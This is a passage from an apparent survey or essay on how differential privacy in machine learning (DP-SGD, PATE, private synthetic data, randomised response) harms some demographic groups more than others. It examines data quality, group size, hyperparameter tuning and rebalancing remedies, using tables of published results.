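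*Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression* (2023) presents a variant of DP-SGD that handles corrupted labels with close to the smallest possible number of records, and attributes this to a clipping bound that adapts during training. Adapting the bound helps partly because the gradients of correctly labeled examples shrink as the model learns, while a fixed bound C lets each mislabeled example keep contributing a gradient of length C. The theory treats the data as one population, so it gives no guarantee for a group with more label errors than the rest.

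### Missing features and weak images

*Access Denied* (2025), a study of algorithm audits, notes that disadvantaged groups tend to have more missing data. Engineers often fill a gap with the feature's average, which is zero after standardising. In a linear model, the gradient for a weight is the error times the feature's value, so a record with a zero there adds nothing to that weight's gradient. If 600 of group B's 1,000 records lack a blood test, only 400 can contribute to the gradient for the test's weight, and the signal falls to 40% of what it would have been.

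Filling in missing tests with zeros also reduces the norm of the patients' inputs, so clipping removes less of the information these records provide about other features. But a patient with a missing test tends to get a score closer to zero, where privacy noise flips predictions most easily. The net effect could help or hurt these patients.

The closest evidence for images is the border test in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, where private accuracy fell as the object took up less of the picture. Accuracy on the digits did not fall with a 26% border, but it fell 3 points with a 62% border and 11 points with a 75% border. On CIFAR-10, it fell 4 points with the smallest border. Moderately poor images may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on an easy task and much more on a hard one.

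These figures are overall accuracies, and every image had the same border. In a hospital, only group B's images might be poor. Group A's clear images could teach the model shapes that also help group B, or they could lead it to rely on details that group B's images lack. A direct test would be to shrink the objects in only one group's images, train with and without privacy, and compare the accuracy gaps between the groups.

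A model can also become less robust while its accuracy stays high. With a border filling half the picture, the private model still classified 95% of digits correctly. When Xu and Chen made small pixel changes chosen to cause errors, it classified only 50% of the bordered digits correctly, compared with 95% of digits without a border. Many of the bordered digits had moved close to the decision boundary.

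### Did good images keep the chest X-ray models fair?

The main claim that data quality matters comes from the Aachen radiograph study, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest quality as one possible reason for their fair result, but they had no low-quality version of the data for comparison.

The study's images differ naturally in quality. Older patients are less able to cooperate while the image is taken, so part of a lung may be cut off, and a pacemaker can cover another part. Differential privacy lowered AUC more for patients over 80 than for patients under 30, which fits the idea that privacy reduces performance more when images are worse. But older patients also have more illnesses at once, which makes any image harder to read. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients did better because their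 images were cleaner, but say this still needs to be validated.

The accuracy results are more mixed. Without privacy, the model was 4.0 points more accurate for patients under 30 than for other patients, and this advantage grew to 7.1 points at ε = 0.29. For patients over 80, however, a disadvantage of 2.7 points shrank to 1.6 points. If poor images were the main cause of harm, this group's disadvantage should have grown.

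The same study also weakens the case for label quality as an explanation. Experienced radiologists labelled both the pancreatic CT scans and the chest images, and the non-private CT model reached an AUC of 0.997, so the CT labels were probably consistent. Privacy still seemed to harm one age group at the strictest budget, and the small training set and lack of pretraining are more likely explanations than poor data. The chest labels also involved judgement, since the researchers counted findings that radiologists had marked "uncertain" as negative.

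Yao and Juarez judge the evidence on data quality inconclusive, which is the better reading, but later in the same survey they cite this study as support for using large, high-quality datasets to reduce unfairness. Blurring one age group's Aachen images, or corrupting its labels, would test the claim without data from new patients.

### Public data that doesn't match

Pretraining on public data adds a second sample with its own bias. Xu and Chen point out that more than 45% of the images in ImageNet come from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, while China and India together supply 3%. They infer that private models that depend on ImageNet may do poorly on tasks related to China and India, but they did not test this.

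They tested a different kind of mismatch. They trained networks without privacy on upright images, rotated the test images, then privately fine-tuned the networks on some of the rotated images and tested them on the rest.

| Rotation | Digits | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 70% | 91% |
| 22.5° | 97% | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 94% | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 94% | 49% | 37% |

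ResNet-18 was 21 points better than the small network on upright images but 12 points worse on images rotated 67.5 degrees, so a strong pretrained network can lose its whole advantage when the private data look different. Xu and Chen do not report private training from scratch on the rotated images, so the test cannot show whether pretraining was worse than no pretraining. They also do not report non-private fine-tuning, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with privacy.

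Their theory does allow pretraining to do harm, but in the theory, rotation mixes the classes' patterns instead of turning images. Each class has a pattern, and rotating the data by an angle θ turns the first class's pattern into cos θ times its old pattern plus sin θ times the second class's. At 67.5 degrees these factors are 0.38 and 0.92, so the first class now looks more like the old second class than the old first class. Private fine-tuning then has to undo what the model learned in pretraining before it can make progress. Turning a photograph of a dog does not make it look like a cat, so the theory describes a harsher shift than the experiment.

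*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that public data helped even when the private task was very different from it. The study took a network pretrained on about two billion captioned web images and tested it on three tasks that it did poorly on without further training. The network scored 51.2% on detecting tumours in images of lymph nodes, where guessing scores 50%, and 1.64% on a satellite-image task with 62 classes. At privacy budgets from 0.3 to 5, private training that started from this network beat private training from scratch on all three tasks, by up to 67%. The gain was at most 4% on the tumour images, where training from scratch already worked fairly well.

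The two results are compatible because pretraining can become less useful as the mismatch grows and still be better than starting from scratch. The networks' pretraining data also differed greatly. Satellite and aerial images made up only 0.03% of the web collection, but with two billion images in total, that is about 600,000.

Thaker and colleagues got the best private results by freezing the pretrained network and training only a final layer. For the tumour task this layer has about 1,000 weights, so the noise vector is far shorter than it would be for a whole network. They explain the gain with a theory that assumes the public and private tasks depend on the same small set of features, so private training only has to learn how to weight them.

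This assumption could fail for one group and hold for another. If pretraining on the public data did not produce a feature that distinguishes illness in group B, a final layer cannot create one, no matter how many of group B's records the hospital adds. Neither study measured accuracy by group, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Private synthetic data as a distorted sample

Some organisations use differential privacy to produce synthetic records, which others can analyse or train on without further privacy loss. These records become the sample, and the generator can change which people it represents.

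Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, compared three synthetic-data generators. PrivBayes adds Laplace noise to tables of counts and draws records from the result. DP-WGAN trains a neural network with DP-SGD. PATE-GAN divides the real data among several "teacher" networks, whose noisy votes train the generator. On census and hospital data, stricter privacy generally made class sizes more equal with PrivBayes and less equal with PATE-GAN. DP-WGAN roughly kept the original sizes for ε above 0.1.

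PrivBayes evens out group sizes because it sets negative noisy counts to zero, which raises small counts on average. Suppose each group's records are spread evenly over 1,000 cells of a table, with 49 people in each group A cell and 1 in each group B cell. With Laplace noise of scale 10, a cell's average count after this step is c + 5e^(−c/10), where c is the true count. Group A's average stays at about 49 and group B's rises from 1 to 5.5, so group B's share grows from 2% to 10%. About four fifths of group B's synthetic records come from noise, even though the sample looks less biased.

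PATE-GAN can omit a group entirely from its synthetic data. When Ganev and colleagues cut the handwritten 8s to a tenth of the largest class, it produced no 8s, even without privacy noise. They suggest the teachers failed to pass on any 8s as real. At strict privacy budgets, PATE-GAN also exaggerated the link between group and label in data where every group had an equal mix of labels, creating a sampling bias absent from the original data.

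On the census and hospital data, classifiers trained on the synthetic records lost more precision on the rarer class as privacy tightened, even when the generator had made class sizes more equal by enlarging that class. The same happened when the generator had shrunk it.

A June 2026 paper, *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, separates the effect of a group's size from that of its data's complexity. Andrey and colleagues generated 40,000 records at a time with known patterns. Every method they tested without strong privacy noise reproduced a group less faithfully when it made up 10% of the data instead of half. Groups with more complicated relationships between their attributes also fared worse when the generator was too simple to represent those relationships, and the two effects added together. With the AIM method, privacy at ε = 1 harmed the more complex group even when the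 groups were the same size.

They then used census records of about 490,000 people, with roughly ten white people for every Black person, and compared one generator for everyone with a separate generator for each combination of race and sex. The table gives AIM's results. Distance measures how far the synthetic data are from the real data for pairs of attributes, from 0 to 100. AUC loss is the drop in a classifier's AUC, in points out of 100, when it is trained on synthetic instead of real records.

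| ε | Generators | Distance, white men | Distance, Black women | AUC loss, white men | AUC loss, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One for everyone | 2.9 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | One per group | 2.6 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | One for everyone | 2.0 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | One per group | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No privacy | One for everyone | 3.2 | 11.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| No privacy | One per group | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

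With a single generator, the distance for Black women is about three to four times the distance for white men at every privacy budget, and even without privacy, so most of the gap comes from the generator fitting the majority rather than from privacy noise. Separate generators nearly halve the distance for Black women at ε = 10. At ε = 1 they barely change it, and the classifier gets worse for both groups.

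Separate generators for each group do not have to divide the privacy budget, because each person's record enters only one of them. But each generator must use only its own group's records to estimate even the patterns that all groups share. If group B has 1,000 of the hospital's 50,000 records, the noise on such a pattern, relative to the count, is fifty times as large as in the pooled data.

Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024), in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*, are more optimistic about separate generators, which they found reduced disparities between groups with little loss of overall quality at practical privacy levels. In the worst case, adding up k separate private estimates makes the noise error in the overall average about √k times as large, or 1.4 times for two groups. Their method assumes that the groups' true sizes are public, which removes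 one source of error. Public population figures could also correct group B's share in the output, but they would add no information about its patients.

Group size alone does not determine the outcome for images either. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) tested private generators of human faces on several datasets and found that stricter privacy lowered image quality for some underrepresented groups but not for others.

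## Which properties matter once the others are held fixed

Most experiments on uneven harm change several properties of a sample at once. When researchers remove men from a set of photographs, they lower both the number of men and their share of the set, and groups of different sizes usually have different mixes of labels too. Finding out whether one property matters by itself requires varying it while holding the others fixed. Group balance is the property that has come closest to being tested this way.

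### Equal numbers of men and women

Esipova and colleagues drew about 14,000 men and 14,000 women from Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a small neural network on four fifths of these records, with and without DP-SGD (ε = 3.41), and tested it on the rest. The table gives averages over five runs, with losses calculated before rounding.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
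|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without privacy | 80.5% | 92.2% | 11.7 points |
| Accuracy with DP-SGD | 69.9% | 88.5% | 18.6 points |
| Loss from privacy | 10.6 points | 3.6 points | 6.9 points |

Privacy added 6.9 points to the gap, with a standard error of 0.3. The groups were the same size, so privacy can widen the gap without an imbalance between them.

But sex was the only attribute they balanced. Demelius and colleagues report that 69% of men and 88% of women in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, and random sampling within each sex preserves those rates. The private model's accuracy for each sex almost exactly matched them, so it did little more than predict a low income for everyone, as in Xu and colleagues' test on the original data. That prediction is wrong more often for men, so the difference in income labels between men and women accounts for nearly the whole result.

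Balancing the labels as well would make the sample much smaller. Adult has only about 1,800 high-earning women, so a sample with equal numbers of high and low earners of each sex could hold about 7,000 records, a quarter of the balanced sample. Any gap in that sample might then be due to its small size.

The training settings also contributed to the gap. On the same balanced data and at the same ε, Esipova and colleagues' variant of DP-SGD was 80.7% accurate for men and 92.3% for women, slightly better than the non-private model. Its learning rate was 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the standard method. So the gap didn't have to widen on this data, even at this privacy budget.

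The other main evidence that imbalance matters little is Tran and colleagues' finding that a group's share of the data was a minor factor. Their very low learning rate weakens this finding, and the Dutch census data contradict it. An added gap can therefore arise without imbalance, but imbalance can still cause a large one.

### The ranking by Yao and Juarez

Yao and Juarez tried to rank the suspected causes by asking which are necessary, meaning that privacy cannot widen a gap without them. They reviewed over 200 papers and kept 20. The table shows their conclusions on five properties of the data.

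| Property | Studies that point to it | Necessary? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dataset | 3 | Probably | Noise shrinks as the dataset grows |
| Unequal distance to the decision boundary | 3 | Probably | At equal distances, noise should harm groups equally |
| Group imbalance | 3 | Probably not | Gaps widened in balanced data |
| Input norms | 1 | Undecided | No direct test |
| Data quality | 1 | Undecided | No direct test |

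They are certain the noise is necessary, because differential privacy works by adding noise. They think the training settings and the model's architecture are unnecessary, arguing that a dataset with enough rare subtypes would produce a gap under any settings.

They treat the undecided properties inconsistently. They mark input norms and data quality as inconclusive in their table but classify both as not necessary in their text, mainly because so few studies support them. A lack of studies can't show that a property is unnecessary. They also cite the smile-detection study by Farrand, Singh and colleagues in their table as evidence both that imbalance contributes to the gap and that it isn't necessary. These findings are compatible, but a reader who skims the ranking could easily take "not necessary" to mean "not important".

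### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Yao and Juarez call a small dataset and unequal distances to the boundary "probably necessary" and infer that the two together are likely to be sufficient. This doesn't follow, because other properties could also be necessary.

As a counterexample, consider the linear model from earlier, where privacy noise shifts each patient's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 0, which is on the boundary, and everyone in group B has a score of 3.

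1. The non-private model is right about group A half the time, since its members have a 50% chance of illness. Noise flips many of these predictions, but the new ones are also right half the time.
2. Noise would have to exceed six standard deviations to flip a prediction for group B, which almost never happens.
3. Neither group loses accuracy, although one is on the boundary and the other is far from it.

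Whether the gap widens depends on the measure. Privacy raises the expected loss by about 0.03 for group A and 0.006 for group B, so the excess risk gap widens. The survey's conclusion might therefore hold for loss but not for accuracy.

Unequal distance from the boundary isn't strictly necessary for a disparity either. Suppose everyone in two groups has a score of 0.4, so everyone is equally far from the boundary, but the feature vectors have length 2 in one group and 8 in the other. If the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise on the scores has standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8. Noise then flips about 2% of predictions in the first group and 31% in the second, and accuracy falls by 0.4 and 6.1 percentage points. Distance predicts harm only relative to input length, which is why Mangold and colleagues divide by a term that includes input length. Input norms, which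 Yao and Juarez leave undecided, therefore belong in the condition they consider probably necessary.

The case that small dataset size matters is stronger, but it has two exceptions. First, in the spam example, clipping pushed the predicted probability of spam to a tenth of the true rate before any noise was added, and collecting more posts with the same clipping bound would not change that. More data reduces the noise in the average, which lets an engineer raise the bound, but the extra data helps only if the bound is raised. Second, a dataset of ten million records can contain a group of twenty, and for that group its own count matters rather than the dataset's.

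Another problem is that some of these properties cause others. A model trained on few examples of group B may place its boundary to suit group A, which leaves more of group B's members close to that boundary. Ranking distance above imbalance would then mean ranking an effect above one of its causes. An experiment that varied group B's share of the data but held its members' distance to the boundary constant would block one of the main ways a small share does harm.

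Yao and Juarez make this confusion more likely by classifying both imbalance and distance as population properties, even though several of the experiments behind their conclusion created or removed imbalance by subsampling.

Yao and Juarez acknowledge that the existing studies are too few and too different to establish which factors dominate or how they interact, and they call for ablation studies, which remove one factor at a time. Their ranking is best read as a list of properties to test first.

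### Does the gap come from bad tuning?

Another objection applies to nearly all the early experiments. If researchers train a private model with settings chosen for a non-private one, it will be less accurate than it could be, and less accurate models often have larger gaps between groups. The data would then matter much less than the experiments suggest.

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, tested this on five tabular datasets. Besides Adult and Compas, they used census data on income and on employment, and LSAC, a dataset of law students for predicting who passes the bar exam. Their groups were combinations of sex and race, and they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest AUC. They searched over learning rates, network depth, clipping bounds and other settings, and averaged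 ten runs of each of three models:

- a non-private model with the best non-private settings;
- a private model with the same settings and ε = 27;
- a private model with its own best settings and ε = 5.

The budgets differ because tuning uses up privacy. In the search, each record was used for training in four of the five runs at ε = 5, for a total of ε = 20. The search over settings adds 2 and the final run adds 5, which brings the total to 27. For a fair comparison, the untuned model got all 27 in a single run.

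| Dataset | AUC, no privacy | AUC, untuned private | AUC, tuned private | Gap, no privacy | Gap, untuned private | Gap, tuned private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.906 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.126 | 0.223 | 0.184 |
| Census income | 0.888 | 0.816 | 0.882 | 0.255 | 0.350 | 0.223 |
| Census employment | 0.884 | 0.811 | 0.870 | 0.340 | 0.313 | 0.207 |
| LSAC | 0.834 | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
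| Compas | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.686 | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.082 |

The tuned private models were more accurate than the untuned ones on every dataset, although their final runs had a much stricter privacy budget. Their AUC gap was smaller than that of the non-private models on three datasets and larger on Adult and LSAC. Their demographic parity gap was smaller on all five. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD doesn't systematically widen disparities and suggest that clipping and noise may help by discouraging overfitting.

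The gaps in this study are hard to measure precisely because each one depends on the best and worst of several groups, some of them tiny. On Adult, the tuned model's equalized odds gap was exactly 0.80 in all ten runs, probably because it depends on only a handful of test cases. Demelius and colleagues ran significance tests on the published results and found that the untuned private model had a significantly larger AUC gap than the non-private one on only two datasets, Adult and census income. Tuning removed this increase on census income but didn't significantly reduce it on Adult. The study therefore gives little evidence that poor tuning generally widens gaps or that good tuning closes them.

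The privacy accounting is also less fair than it looks, because the untuned model's ε = 27 covers only its training run and not the non-private search that produced its settings. Papernot and Steinke (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that settings chosen from non-private runs can leak private information. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a search leaks only modestly more than a single run if every candidate run is private.

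### Accurate private models of chest X-rays

Berrada and colleagues make a similar argument for images, with much larger models. They pretrained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million public images, then privately fine-tuned it on two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000 images).

| Collection | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC at ε = 1 |
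|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 90.0 | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 81.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 |

They then divided the MIMIC-CXR patients by combinations of age, sex and race and compared each group's AUC with the average for everyone, over 20 runs. At ε = 8, the differences were similar with and without privacy. The change with privacy varied more for small groups but averaged close to zero at every group size. They report the same pattern for CheXpert and for models trained from scratch on smaller datasets. They infer that the larger gaps in earlier work aren't intrinsic to private training, particularly when the private model is nearly as accurate as a strong non-private one.

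If privacy lowers overall accuracy only slightly, a large group can't have lost much, but a small group can. A group with 2% of the patients could lose 20 points of accuracy and lower the overall figure by only 0.4 points. The results for small groups are therefore the informative ones, but they are also the noisiest. Berrada and colleagues caution that a group may need some minimum size before it does as well as it would without privacy.

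Data properties could still matter despite this result. Both collections are large, and the network had already learned most of what it needed about images in pretraining. The theories in earlier sections also predict little harm under those conditions. But the study does show that DP-SGD doesn't always widen gaps.

### Where tuning helped and where it didn't

Demelius and colleagues tested the claim about tuning on six datasets. They gave tuned and untuned private models the same privacy budget, ε = 5, and chose the best of three clipping bounds for the untuned models too, so that clipping alone couldn't explain a difference. For the smaller tabular datasets they tried every combination of settings, 128 without privacy and 384 with it. The table gives the accuracy gap between two groups, or between the digits 2 and 8, when they tuned for accuracy.

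| Dataset | Smaller group and its share | Gap, no privacy | Gap, reused settings | Gap, tuned private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women, 32% | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Compas | Women, 18% | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Census employment | People with a vision difficulty, 2% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| CelebA | People wearing eyeglasses, 7% | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Digits | The digit 8, 0.9% | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

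On LSAC, the sixth dataset, Demelius and colleagues mark the tuned gap as a significant improvement, but their detailed results list it as 9.2 points, up from 2.2, which is probably a misprint.

Tuning improved overall accuracy on every dataset, but it narrowed the accuracy gap only on Adult, Compas and LSAC. The effect was clearest on Compas, where the private model with reused settings had nearly stopped predicting re-arrests. With its own settings, it was 65% accurate, about the same as the non-private model, and the gap closed. On the digits and CelebA, the gaps did not change.

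These results suggest that tuning can fix a model that has collapsed towards a single prediction, but can't make up for what a model fails to learn about a rare group. In the three datasets where the smaller group had less than 10% of the data, tuning never removed a significant accuracy gap. Census employment had no such gap, but its AUC gap grew from 3.5 points without privacy to 4.5 with reused settings and was still 4.3 after tuning. Three datasets are too few to settle this, and in CelebA the smaller group differs in more than size. The CelebA model predicts sex, and 80% of the people wearing eyeglasses are men, against 39% of everyone else. A model that treats eyeglasses as a sign of being male will misclassify women who wear them, and they appear in only 2,715 of about 200,000 images.

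Across the full range of settings, private models with similar accuracy also had similar gaps. Demelius and colleagues conclude that tuning for fairness and accuracy together would gain little over tuning for accuracy alone. They didn't count the privacy used up by their search for settings. They expect a private search, which is less likely to find the best settings, to give similar results.

On this evidence, poor settings inflated some of the early gaps, as critics argued, especially on tabular data with moderately sized groups. Having little training data for a group still widens gaps after careful tuning, at least for networks trained from scratch.

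### Other ways of making a model private

If a property of the data causes harm under every private method, differential privacy itself is the likely cause, whereas harm that appears only under DP-SGD more likely comes from clipping. Researchers have made few such comparisons between methods, and Yao and Juarez summarise most of them.

In PATE, the teacher method that PATE-GAN adapts, teachers take a noisy vote on labels for public examples, and a student model learns from the winning labels. Uniyal and colleagues (2021) compared PATE with DP-SGD on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. According to Yao and Juarez, PATE also harmed groups unevenly, but significantly less than DP-SGD did. PATE doesn't clip the teachers' gradients, so a teacher can still learn from the large gradients of unusual examples. But the number of examples in a rare class matters even more directly,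 because the teachers divide the data among themselves. If 100 teachers share 500 images of the digit 8, each gets five, against about 60 of every other digit. PATE also needs public unlabelled data, which a hospital may not have.

Output perturbation adds noise to the finished parameters and needs no clipping when the loss already limits how much one record can affect them. Mangold and colleagues tried it alongside DP-SGD on CelebA and census data, and Yao and Juarez report no significant difference between the two methods on any of four fairness measures. This fits the view that dataset size and distance to the decision boundary matter under both methods. However, both methods changed fairness only slightly in these experiments, so a difference in harm between them would have been hard to detect.

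Randomised response protects people before anyone collects their data. Each person reports a true answer with some probability and a false one otherwise, and at ε = 1 a yes-or-no answer is true 73% of the time. According to Yao and Juarez, Carey and colleagues found that this method did not affect accuracy unevenly across groups. Makhlouf and colleagues found that randomising several sensitive attributes reduced disparities further.

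A calculation suggests why the harm looks more even. Suppose the hospital uses ε = 1 to estimate the share of smokers in each group, with 49,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B.

| Method | Privacy error, group B | Privacy error, group A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise on each group's count | 0.14 points | 0.003 points | 49 |
| Randomised response | 3.0 points | 0.43 points | 7 |

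With randomised response, every person adds a little noise, so the error falls with the square root of a group's count instead of the count itself. This makes the ratio between the groups' errors smaller, but mostly by making results much worse for group A, the majority. Group A's error is about 150 times as large as with Laplace noise, and group B's is more than 20 times as large.

The number of training examples from a group matters under every method here, though to different degrees. Gradient length matters mainly in algorithms that clip gradients. The evidence on distance to the decision boundary covers DP-SGD and output perturbation. In PATE, a close vote among teachers probably has the same effect as being near the boundary.

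### An experiment that would separate the properties

A factorial experiment tests several properties in every combination, so that each one's effect can be estimated with the others held fixed. Nobody appears to have run one on the properties of training data under differential privacy.

Real groups differ in too many ways to be useful here. An experimenter could instead take a large public dataset, such as the 1.6 million census records on income, divide it at random into groups A and B, and then swap the meaning of two features for group B. The model would have to learn group B's pattern separately, and every other difference between the groups would be one that the experimenter had chosen. Half of each group would have each label, to avoid the problem in the balanced Adult test. Five properties would then take two values each:

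| Property | Low-risk value | High-risk value |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's count | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Group B's share | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong labels in group B's training data | None | 20% |
| Features in group B that carry no information | None | Enough to double the input length |
| Group B's members near the boundary | As they come | Mostly near |

Total size isn't listed separately because a group's count and share determine it. With 1,000 people from group B, a share of 2% means 50,000 records and a share of 20% means 5,000. Share can't change while count and total are both fixed, so a study that reports an effect of "imbalance" has to specify whether the count, the total, or both changed.

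Distance to the boundary depends on the model, so the experimenter could train a reference model on records that the experiment doesn't otherwise use and choose group B's members based on that model's confidence.

The design has 32 combinations. Tuning a private and a non-private model in each, with 50 settings per model, takes 3,200 runs, and 20 final runs of each model add 1,280 more. The networks are small, so the whole experiment is feasible. A well-chosen half of the combinations would still be enough to estimate each property's effect and each pair's interaction, provided that interactions among three or more properties are negligible.

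The interactions deserve the most attention, because *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* makes a specific prediction about them. At a fixed privacy budget and number of steps, the part of its bound due to privacy noise is inversely proportional to a group's count and grows with the amount of irrelevant variation in the group's inputs. Suppose reducing the count makes this term ten times as large and adding irrelevant features doubles it. Together, the two changes make it 20 times as large if their effects multiply, but 11 times as large if they add.

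The same bound predicts that a group's share has a separate effect. Its term for finite-sample error is inversely proportional to the product of the share and the square root of the total dataset size. Raising group B's share from 2% to 20% while keeping its count at 1,000 would cut this term by about two thirds. Non-private models also have finite-sample error, so only a comparison with non-private training would show how much of the improvement is related to privacy.

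The experimenter should record loss as well as accuracy on a large test set with correct labels for both groups. Accuracy can stay level as noise builds up and then drop suddenly, so two properties that each seem harmless when judged by accuracy may have left the model close to that drop.

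## Resampling, reweighting and changed clipping

Without a factorial experiment, testing remedies is a rougher way to identify the causes. If changing one property of the data or the algorithm narrows the gap that privacy adds, that property was probably part of the cause. However, most remedies also change the amount of noise or the size of each training step.

### Copying the rare examples

The usual fix for a rare class is to repeat its examples until the classes are balanced. In the digit experiment, that means using each of the 500 images of the digit 8 twelve times. One person's image could then contribute as much as 12C to the sum of gradients instead of C, so the noise has to be 12 times larger to give the same guarantee. The table shows an average batch if each copy is as likely to be included as the original image was.

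| Training set | Most the 8s can add | Most the 2s can add | Noise in one direction | Ratio for the 8s | Ratio for the 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3C | 28C | 0.8C | 2.9 | 35 |
| 8s copied, noise raised | 28C | 28C | 9.6C | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 8s copied, noise unchanged | 28C | 28C | 0.8C | 35 | 35 |

If the noise is raised, the signal from the 8s is no stronger relative to it, and the signal from every other digit falls to the same level. If the noise is unchanged, the signal from the 8s grows stronger, but the people who supplied them lose privacy. Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that ε grows in proportion to the number of copies, so with 12 copies a stated ε of 1 becomes 12. They also multiply δ by 12, which is too optimistic, because the standard bound for 12 records at ε = 1 multiplies δ by about 95,000. Drawing each 8 twelve times as often, without copying it, weakens the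 guarantee for those people in much the same way.

### Reweighting as a test of group share

Xu and colleagues tested a method similar to copying examples. They clipped every gradient as usual, multiplied it by a weight inversely proportional to its group's number of examples in the batch, and raised the noise to match the largest weight. This changes a group's share of each update without changing its number of examples.

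On the unbalanced digits, the 8s and the 2s each lost 15.1 points of accuracy to privacy, compared with 68 and 7 respectively under ordinary DP-SGD. However, overall accuracy fell by 15.0 points instead of 10.8. The 8s improved even though their signal was no stronger relative to the noise, probably because a weight of about 11 also made their training steps 11 times as large, and the steps in this experiment were too small to begin with. Raising the clipping bound to 5 for all examples worked better for both digits.

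In the Dutch census sample with 30,000 men and 10,000 women, by contrast, reweighting raised the private model's accuracy for women from 47% to 73%, while accuracy for men fell from 75% to 69%. The women's accuracy then nearly matched that in the original sample, which had three times as many women. Women therefore lost accuracy in the unbalanced sample mostly because the men's records outweighed theirs, not because their records were too few to learn from despite the noise.

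On the Adult data, reweighting changed nothing, probably because the private model still predicted a low income for nearly everyone.

### Rebalancing methods that survive privacy

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rosenblatt and colleagues also examined more sophisticated ways to rebalance classes, two of which fail.

SMOTE creates artificial rare examples by picking a point on the line between a rare example and one of its nearest neighbours. Changing one record can change every artificial point built from it, and in high dimensions one record can be a near neighbour of many others. With 25 features and one new point per rare example, training at a nominal ε of 1 gives a true ε of about 213. A record can't be a neighbour of more rare records than the dataset contains, so with 500 rare records the same argument gives an ε nearer 100, which is still too weak a guarantee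 to be useful.

Bagging trains many models on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by voting. An earlier paper argued that the random sampling makes bagging private by itself. But by that paper's formula, drawing just one record in total across all the models gives a δ of 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset. Sampling alone therefore cannot keep δ below 1/n. Making each model private avoids this, but the models have to split the privacy budget, and each trains on only a few rare examples.

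Private synthetic data works better because the analyst can draw equal numbers of artificial records from each class without further privacy loss. However, the generator still has to learn what the rare class looks like from the same few people.

Class weights can also be used with differential privacy if the algorithm applies them before it limits each person's influence. In DP-SGD, a weight multiplies the loss before clipping, so no clipped gradient exceeds C and the noise stays the same. But clipping then undoes much of the weighting. In the earlier spam example, suppose ordinary posts get 1/31 of the weight of spam posts because they are 31 times as common. Without clipping, a model that gives every post the same probability would settle at 50%. With C = 1, the 8 spam posts pull the prediction up by 8 in total, and the ordinary posts pull it down by 80 times the predicted probability.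 The model therefore settles at 10%, which is far better than the 0.3% it reaches without weights but still far from balanced.

The researchers compared four private methods on eight tabular datasets with 336 to 11,183 records. The common class was 8.6 to 130 times as large as the rare one, and ε ranged from 0.05 to 5. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Recall is the share of the rare class that the model correctly identifies.

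| Method | AUC | Recall | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, then boosted decision trees | 1.45 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
| Logistic regression | 2.77 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Logistic regression with class weights | 3.19 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| Transformer with class weights, trained with DP-SGD | 2.89 | 3.70 | 3.37 |

Weights improved logistic regression on measures that suit unbalanced classes and lowered its AUC, but the differences are small. The synthetic-data method ranked first on every measure except recall. Some of its lead may come from its decision trees, a stronger type of model that the other methods didn't use. It also took over 50 GPU hours and works only with few features; these datasets had 6 to 32.

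The rare classes had only about 30 to 390 examples. The synthetic-data method did best, and was most stable at small ε, on the two datasets with the most rare-class examples. So the number of rare-class examples still matters even after an analyst equalises the class shares.

### Rewriting text to balance it

Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested counterfactual data augmentation as a remedy, which adds new text instead of repeating old text. It copies each training sentence and swaps the gendered words, so a sentence about a male doctor also appears as one about a female doctor. They used a list of 124 word pairs.

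They fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small language model with 82 million parameters, and had it complete pairs of prompts that differed only in a gendered word. Another program scored the completions for toxicity. Completions about women scored higher than those about men by 0.016 without privacy, 0.052 at ε = 3 and 0.087 at ε = 20. Oddly, the gap grew as privacy loosened from ε = 3 to ε = 20, though bias generally declined at larger ε across their six measures.

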